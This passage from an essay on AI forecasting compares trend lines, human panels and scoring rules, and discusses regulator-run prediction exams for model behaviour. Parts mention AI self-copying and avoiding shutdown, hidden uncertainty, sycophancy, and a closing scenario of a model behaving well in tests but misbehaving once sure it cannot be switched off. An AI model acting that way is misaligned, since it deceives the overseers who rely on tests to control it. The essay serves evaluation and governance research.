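AI Digest's yearly surveys are more relevant. Cotra, who answered the survey for 2025, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about revenue, which respondents as a group also underestimated.

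These surveys compare people's forecasts with outcomes. To show whether judgement helped, they would also need a trend line fitted to the data available by the same deadline. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025), the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model during that time. The median therefore combines forecasts from people who had seen o3's scores and people who had not. A trend line that used those scores would have had an unfair advantage over the early respondents, while one fitted in November would have had less information than the late respondents.

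People forecasting METR's time horizon mostly start from a trend line and adjust it. Cotra based her January 2026 forecast of 24 hours on the long-run trend, which implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She added a little because growth might have sped up. The adjustment was in the right direction but, as she soon concluded, far too small. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a similar correction. Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their doubling-time estimates from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because METR had revised its own trend and partly because new models had stayed on the fast trend.

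However, different groups adjust very differently. Traders on the betting site Manifold gave a 70% chance to a doubling time below four and a half months in *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a question that also appears in AI Digest's 2026 survey. The LEAP panel's forecast for the end of 2026 implied about seven months. The traders may have seen later results, and the panel was forecasting the 80% horizon instead of the 50% one, but the gap is still large for people looking at much the same chart. LEAP's groups also disagreed about when a model would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute gives medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

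So far, the AI evidence favours starting from a trend line. People's main contribution was noticing that the line had become steeper, but they noticed late and adjusted too little. A rule that always used the recent trend would have done as well as they did on METR's chart, although nobody could be sure in 2024 that it was the right rule.

### Combining the two

A forecaster doesn't have to choose between a person and a formula, because averaging them can beat both. If their errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation ρ, the error of the average has the standard deviation

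½ × √(s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂)

Suppose a trend line is typically off by 10 percentage points on a benchmark and a panel of forecasters by 12. If the correlation between their errors is 0.2, the average of the two forecasts is typically off by 8.5 points, which is better than either alone. If the correlation is 0.9, the average is off by 10.7 points, which is worse than the trend line alone. Panels that anchor on the trend line, as LEAP's seem to, will share most of its errors. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of many people's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but no AI contest appears to have published scores for the average of a panel and a trend line.

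Another way to combine human judgement with a formula is to have people rank the cases and then correct their numbers statistically. Goel and colleagues paid internet users three cents per forecast for football games and averaged the answers of those who said they were confident. These amateurs distinguished likely from unlikely wins better than the formula did (0.18 against 0.14 on the study's measure of discrimination), but their calibration error was five times as large. Statistical correction can reduce calibration error, so the amateurs' forecasts were more useful than their raw score suggested. Forecasts by METR's developers may also be more useful than their raw score suggests, if the developers can tell which tasks suit AI.

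Longer forecasts often apply a formula to numbers that a person has estimated. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Kokotajlo's inputs for a model of how AI speeds up coding. He estimates the present speed-up at 2 times, after weighing METR's trial results of 1.04 to 1.2, an Anthropic staff survey with an average of 4, and a colleague's estimate of 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. He also estimates that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. If that rate held for a year, a speed-up of 2 would grow to about 6.3. Starting from 1.04, which he regards as something like a lower bound, the same formula gives about 1.2. Nearly all of the difference between these results comes from the judgement about the present speed-up.

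### Whether a good near-term record carries over

The further ahead a question looks, the less data a formula has to draw on and the more widely people disagree. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would triple the growth rate of effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) by 2029, while the median superforecaster gave 8%. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100 can differ by a factor of more than 100.

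One way to choose between forecasts on distant questions is to trust the people who have been most accurate on nearer ones. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with the 2022 tournament, dividing participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 settled questions and comparing the groups' estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

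This result doesn't show that near-term skill is useless for distant questions. A score on only 38 questions is a rough measure of skill, so the analysis could have missed a real correlation between skill and beliefs about 2100. Even a strong correlation would have shown only what accurate near-term forecasters believe about 2100, because nobody knows whether people who are accurate over three years are also accurate over eighty.

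In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in spring 2023. It asked them to look for "cruxes", events mostly before 2030 that would shift their estimates for 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants who changed their estimates gave reasons unrelated to the discussions. The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain their disagreement.

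One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or about 5%.

It is hard to find a better crux, because two people can expect a finding to narrow their disagreement only if they disagree about how likely it is. Suppose Ruth puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and Sam puts it at 1%, a gap of 19 points. Ruth thinks the dangerous finding is 80% likely, and would move to 24% if it came and 4% if it didn't. Sam thinks it is 20% likely, and would move to 3% or 0.5%. The gap would be 21 points after the finding and 3.5 without it, so Ruth expects an average gap of 17.5 points and Sam expects 7. If they agreed on how likely the finding was, they would both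 expect a gap of at least 19 points, because each person's present estimate is the average of their two possible later ones, weighted by likelihood. People who disagree about 2100 but expect the same 2020s therefore can't expect a bet on the 2020s to bring them closer.

The participants came close to this position. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). They also gave similar chances to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years (30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned). But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Most of that difference will remain in 2030 whatever happens before then.

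The sample was small, and the concerned participants came through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Other people might find better cruxes, and the institute invited readers to try.

### Scoring forecasts without an outcome

A forecast about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward the forecaster, so several researchers have proposed scoring forecasts against other forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2021, forecasters work in two separate groups and each person predicts the other group's median. A forecaster might think the chance of a catastrophe is 10%. If she assumes that the other group is equally careful and has the same evidence, her best guess at its median is also 10%, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

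That assumption fails when a forecaster thinks the others are wrong. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. Suppose a forecaster had privately thought it was 50% likely, and the organisers had used reciprocal scoring, with a penalty equal to the squared distance from the group's 2.3%. Her penalty would have been 0.23 for an honest answer and zero for copying the group. AI did reach the gold-medal standard, so the honest answer would have had the better Brier score, 0.25 compared with 0.95 for the copied one.

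The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, tries to protect minority opinions. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns

log(share who gave it / share people expected to give it)

and people earn more if they predict the shares well. Suppose 30% of experts say that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, when everyone had expected only 20% to say so. With natural logarithms, "yes" earns log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and "no" earns log(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than people expected.

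Prelec argues that people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Someone who believes "yes" will usually expect more "yes" answers than the rest of the group does, so she expects "yes" to be surprisingly common and gains by saying it. This requires a large group whose members reason from the same starting assumptions, and the sceptical and concerned forecasters of 2023 clearly started from different ones.

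Related methods use better-informed forecasters as a substitute for the truth. In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) score most participants against the market's last forecast, made by someone who has seen all the earlier ones. In *Collective Revelation*, Goel, Reeves and Pennock aim for a method that also gives more weight to people who know more, again without an observed outcome.

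All these methods can help a group report what it knows, but they can't correct an error that everyone shares. They may also make such errors more persistent by giving people another reason to agree with their peers. Both groups in the 2023 project already relied heavily on their peers, since one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether those peers would change their minds by 2030.

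### Two tests

AI Digest could use its next surveys to test whether people or fitted models predict better on near-term questions. On the day a survey closes, it could publish forecasts from three fixed formulas based on no change, the long-run trend and the recent trend. It could then score the respondents, the formulas and averages of the two on the same questions. The most informative questions would be those where the respondents' forecasts differed from the recent trend. If the respondents were usually closer to the result on those questions, they can recognise when the trend formula misses something important, and decision-makers should let them overrule it. If not, people would do better to choose the questions and leave the forecasts to the trend formula.

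The comparison on distant questions will have to wait until at least 2030, when the next group of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The institute can then check whether the people who did best on the questions settled by 2025 also do best on those settled in 2030. If they do, their records will deserve some weight for forecasts up to perhaps a decade ahead, but the case for using them beyond that will still rest on argument. Otherwise, there will be little reason to consult their records about 2100.

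Researchers can test reciprocal scoring much sooner by using it on questions that will have answers within a year, then scoring the same forecasts against what happened. The important comparison is between the two rankings on questions that most of the panel got wrong.

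## How to examine a predictor before relying on it

Most of the evidence about the five candidates comes from forecasts they chose to make, on different questions and with different information. Someone who has to rely on a predictor could learn more by giving it an exam. Alan Chan proposed one, which he calls a prediction evaluation, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, an April 2024 post on the blog of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. He argues that a developer that cannot predict how its model will do on a few more tests probably cannot predict how it will behave with the public, who will use it in far more varied situations.

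### Chan's proposal

Chan's main example is a regulator that has to approve certain high-risk models before release:

1. The developer submits its model and the results of its own tests.
2. The regulator builds further tests of the same kind, with more varied inputs.
3. The regulator describes these tests in detail to the developer's staff, who work under supervision so that they can't run them.
4. For each test, the staff predict whether the model will succeed, yes or no.
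5. Someone runs the tests, and the regulator compares the results with the predictions.

If the first tests covered the model's ability to help make certain chemical weapons, the further tests could cover different weapons. Testers could also give the model extra tools, such as web search, because users may do the same. A developer whose predictions are right only about half the time has shown little understanding of its model. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring after release, or block the release until the developer's predictions improve.

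The obvious way to cheat is to run the tests and report the results as predictions. Besides supervision, Chan suggests describing the tests only in general terms, or describing only some of them, and limiting the staff's time, computing power or contact with the model. The limits must be loose enough that someone could still predict a well-understood model. The regulator also has to guard against a developer that runs the tests itself and alters the results to match its predictions. The forum post *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* similarly proposes that developers be required to predict a model's outputs, possibly at intervals during training. Each attempt would use new prompts, so that a developer that failed could not pass the next time by memorising the answers.

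Chan admits that nobody knows what counts as a good result. One standard he suggests is how well a control group predicts, made up of independent people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. A developer that predicts worse than the group probably doesn't understand how its test results carry over to new situations.

Chan also worries about how to treat errors in different directions. Underestimating a dangerous ability can do more harm than overestimating it, so a regulator may want to penalise underestimates more heavily. Suppose the developer loses 5 points for a wrong "no" and 1 point for a wrong "yes". If it thinks the model has a 20% chance of completing a dangerous task, it expects to lose 0.2 × 5 = 1 point by answering "no" and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points by answering "yes". It will therefore answer "yes" whenever it thinks the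 model has more than a one in six chance of completing a task, and its answers will exaggerate what the model can do. Chan suggests grading the developer's written reasoning as well, or penalising developers that consistently overestimate over several examinations.

### A common examination

Chan's procedure examines one predictor at a time. He mentions developers, regulators and companies that use AI as possible subjects, but he doesn't propose a contest among different kinds of predictor. The right-hand column of this table extends his proposal to all five candidates, and the additions are not his:

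| | Chan's proposal | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | One developer, regulator or user | All five candidates |
| Questions | Further tests of one model | Single tasks, a whole model's scores or failure rates, and the state of the field |
| Answers | Yes or no | Probabilities, or ranges for quantities |
| Access | Limited to prevent cheating | The same for everyone at first, then deliberately varied |
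| Standard | Perhaps a control group | A control group and simple formulas fixed in advance |
| Publication | Left open | Every prediction, whatever the result |
| Grade | Accuracy, perhaps with a heavier penalty for underestimates | Accuracy and signed error, reported separately |

Predictors have no reason to exaggerate if the examiner asks for probabilities and scores them with a proper scoring rule. A regulator that wants to be cautious should build that caution into its decision, for example by refusing any model with more than a 5% forecast chance of completing a dangerous task. The examiner can then use signed error to check whether a predictor tends to be too optimistic.

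The examiner would keep the questions sealed until everyone was ready to answer. Each participant would then publish a digital fingerprint of its answer file, a short code that anyone can calculate from the file but that doesn't reveal its contents. Once the results were in, the participants would release their files, and any altered file would no longer match its fingerprint. *Foresight Arena* (2026) points out that most tests of AI forecasters rely on a central authority to record predictions honestly and score them correctly. It keeps its own records on a public blockchain, but for an examination held a few times a year, posting the fingerprints on several public websites would probably be enough.

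AI systems need extra supervision because they can quickly search for the answers. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, asked language models to predict benchmark scores from descriptions of the tests. An audit found that GPT-5, using its built-in web search, could identify about 70% of the papers that contained the answers, so the researchers replaced the search with a tool that blocked those papers.

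Varying predictors' access to information would show how much each kind improves their predictions. In a first round, everyone would get the same test results and descriptions. In a second, the developer could also use its private logs, and the outside evaluator could use whatever its agreement allowed. In a small test of this kind, Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict a missing benchmark score. Its median error was 3.5 points when it was given the names of the models and benchmarks and 4.7 when it was not, while their fitted model, BenchPress, had an error of 4.6 on the same scores. The names may have helped GPT-5.5 recall published results, which is another reason to use new questions.

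Sheahan and Carroll varied access differently when they used public conversations to predict how often OpenAI's models would misbehave. When the grading software could not read a model's private reasoning, which outsiders rarely see, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Access to this reasoning therefore seems to improve predictions little overall, but without it, predictions of how often a model hides its uncertainty became about three times worse.

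A predictor can do worse than a baseline even when it has unlimited access. In one comparison in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models saw the exact questions that researchers had used to measure their behaviour, but the correlation between their predictions and that behaviour was only 0.20, and a prediction made without consulting the model did better.

### How many questions

Suppose a predictor is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions. To distinguish it from someone who flips a coin, an examiner needs enough questions that luck is an unlikely explanation. By the usual standards, a coin-flipper should have only a 5% chance of appearing different from chance in either direction, and the real predictor should have an 80% chance of being recognised. The number of questions is then

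n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much luck affects each person's answers, and the denominator is the difference the examiner wants to detect. With 194 questions, the pass mark is about 57%, or 111 correct answers. Halving the difference makes the examination about four times as long:

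| Share of correct answers | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

These figures apply when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Otherwise, the examiner has to balance the questions or compare the predictor with someone who always gives the more common answer.

Related questions add less information than independent ones. If questions come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between a predictor's successes within a group, the examiner must multiply the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.9, so the examiner needs about 369 questions instead of 194. With a correlation of 0.3, the examiner needs about 718.

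An examiner can find enough questions about single tasks in a day, but questions about whole models are much scarcer. Suppose each new model provides 20 questions with a correlation of 0.1 between them. Recognising a predictor who is right 60% of the time would take about 563 questions, or 28 models. Recognising one who is right 70% of the time would take about seven models. The examination would therefore have to include models from several developers. An examination using questions about the whole field would take years.

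Ranking two good predictors is harder than showing that one of them does better than chance. Suppose a developer and an evaluator answer the same questions, and only the developer is right on 15% of them while only the evaluator is right on 10%. Detecting this 5-point difference in accuracy takes about 783 independent questions. Asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers can reduce that number because probabilities contain more information, but 20 questions will rarely be enough to identify the better of two good predictors.

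### What people have tried

OpenAI's study of GPT-5.4, by Williams and colleagues, comes closest to a real trial, and it cites Chan's proposal. The researchers filed their predictions, hypotheses, baselines and scoring rule in a public registry on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They filed revised predictions on 20 April and looked at the results the next day. Their paper gives a forecast and an outcome for each of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

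But nobody from outside examined the predictors. OpenAI chose the questions, made the forecasts, supplied the baselines and graded the answers with its own model. After seeing the results, the researchers found that they had registered the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 cases per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. The mistake made their method look better. The simulation beat the previous model's rates in 12 of 20 categories before the correction (p = 0.20) and in 11 after it (p = 0.66). OpenAI disclosed the error and reported the corrected result, but an independent judge with access to the logs might have found the error before anyone saw the results.

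An examiner can also calculate the signed error from the published rates. OpenAI's forecasts were too low in 12 categories and too high in seven, with an average error of −11 cases per 100,000. Copying the previous model's rates would have given an average of −12. Excluding the fabricated facts category, OpenAI's average shrinks to −1.5. A reader who saw only the overall average might conclude that the company was generally too optimistic, so an examiner should also publish the individual errors.

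Williams and colleagues recommend putting such forecasts, and later their results, in system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's safety. OpenAI could do this easily because its system cards already report on these categories of misbehaviour. As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published a full set of forecasts in a system card and then graded them, and no regulator appears to have held a prediction evaluation.

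Park and colleagues came closer to a common examination by giving three of the five candidates the same kind of question. They collected descriptions of tests from research papers and asked for predictions of the score GPT-4 or GPT-4o had achieved. On 1,523 results reported in 2025, GPT-5 was off by 14.8 points on average. Two fitted models that used the wording of the descriptions were off by about 21, and always predicting the average score would have been off by 23. Seven doctoral students made 20 predictions each and were off by 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for the average score on those questions. GPT-5 was more accurate than the students on the same questions.

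This doesn't settle which candidate is best. The students were few, the fitted models were simple, and GPT-5 might have seen some of the answers. To address the last problem, Park and colleagues had GPT-5 predict 79 results from new papers that outside search engines had not yet indexed. With web search, its average error was 14.1 points, so memory probably doesn't explain its success. However, the experiments in those papers were already finished.

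Registering a plan for models that don't exist yet is a stronger guarantee. On 25 March 2026, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its analysis and the rules for which future models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI would count. It then applied the plan to six models released after that date. A common examination could choose its models the same way, so that nobody could select the easy ones afterwards. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting AI tests, includes a simpler step, in which evaluators register the performance they expect, relative to a baseline, before they run a test.

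### Whether the examination is worth the trouble

Chan raises two objections to his own idea. A developer that is unsure how its test results carry over could run more tests. If these also suggest that the model is safe, he writes, the developer may be justified in trusting it, even if some results were surprising.

He is probably right about benchmark scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a few scores for a new model improved their predictions more than additional data on older models did. But a developer can't test every situation its users will create. If the extra tests keep surprising its staff, the untested situations probably will too. Nobody will know how often the staff were surprised unless they wrote down what they expected, and doing so adds little work if the developer is running the tests anyway. The objection is stronger against a supervised examination with several teams,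 which only a decision with serious consequences could justify.

Chan's other objection is that predictors, or the models they predict, may not differ enough to make individual examinations useful. If everyone predicts badly, a regulator needs to learn that only once. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's simulation did about as well as copying the old rates, despite using the company's private data, whereas the predictors in Park and colleagues' study differed by several points.

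Models differ in how predictable they are. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) used the rate of unsafe or sycophantic (flattering) answers on one set of questions to predict the rate on other sets. It fitted a straight line to data from some models and tested it on a model left out of the fit. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always giving the left-out model's average. Of 90 tests, 32 scored above 0.9 and another 40 between 0.5 and 0.9. The 50 tests on unsafe answers had a median score of 0.67, but seven of them scored below zero. A regulator who had seen only the good results would have trusted the line too much for some models, which is a reason to repeat the examination when a new model arrives.

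A predictor with excellent results may still fail on the cases that matter most. A model could behave well in every test and misbehave only when it has evidence that testers can't fake, such as proof that nobody can switch it off. No examiner can include that situation, and skill at predicting ordinary test results may be weak evidence that a predictor would get it right. Regulators could reasonably delay a release because a predictor got a bad grade, but they should not treat a good grade as proof that a catastrophe is unlikely.
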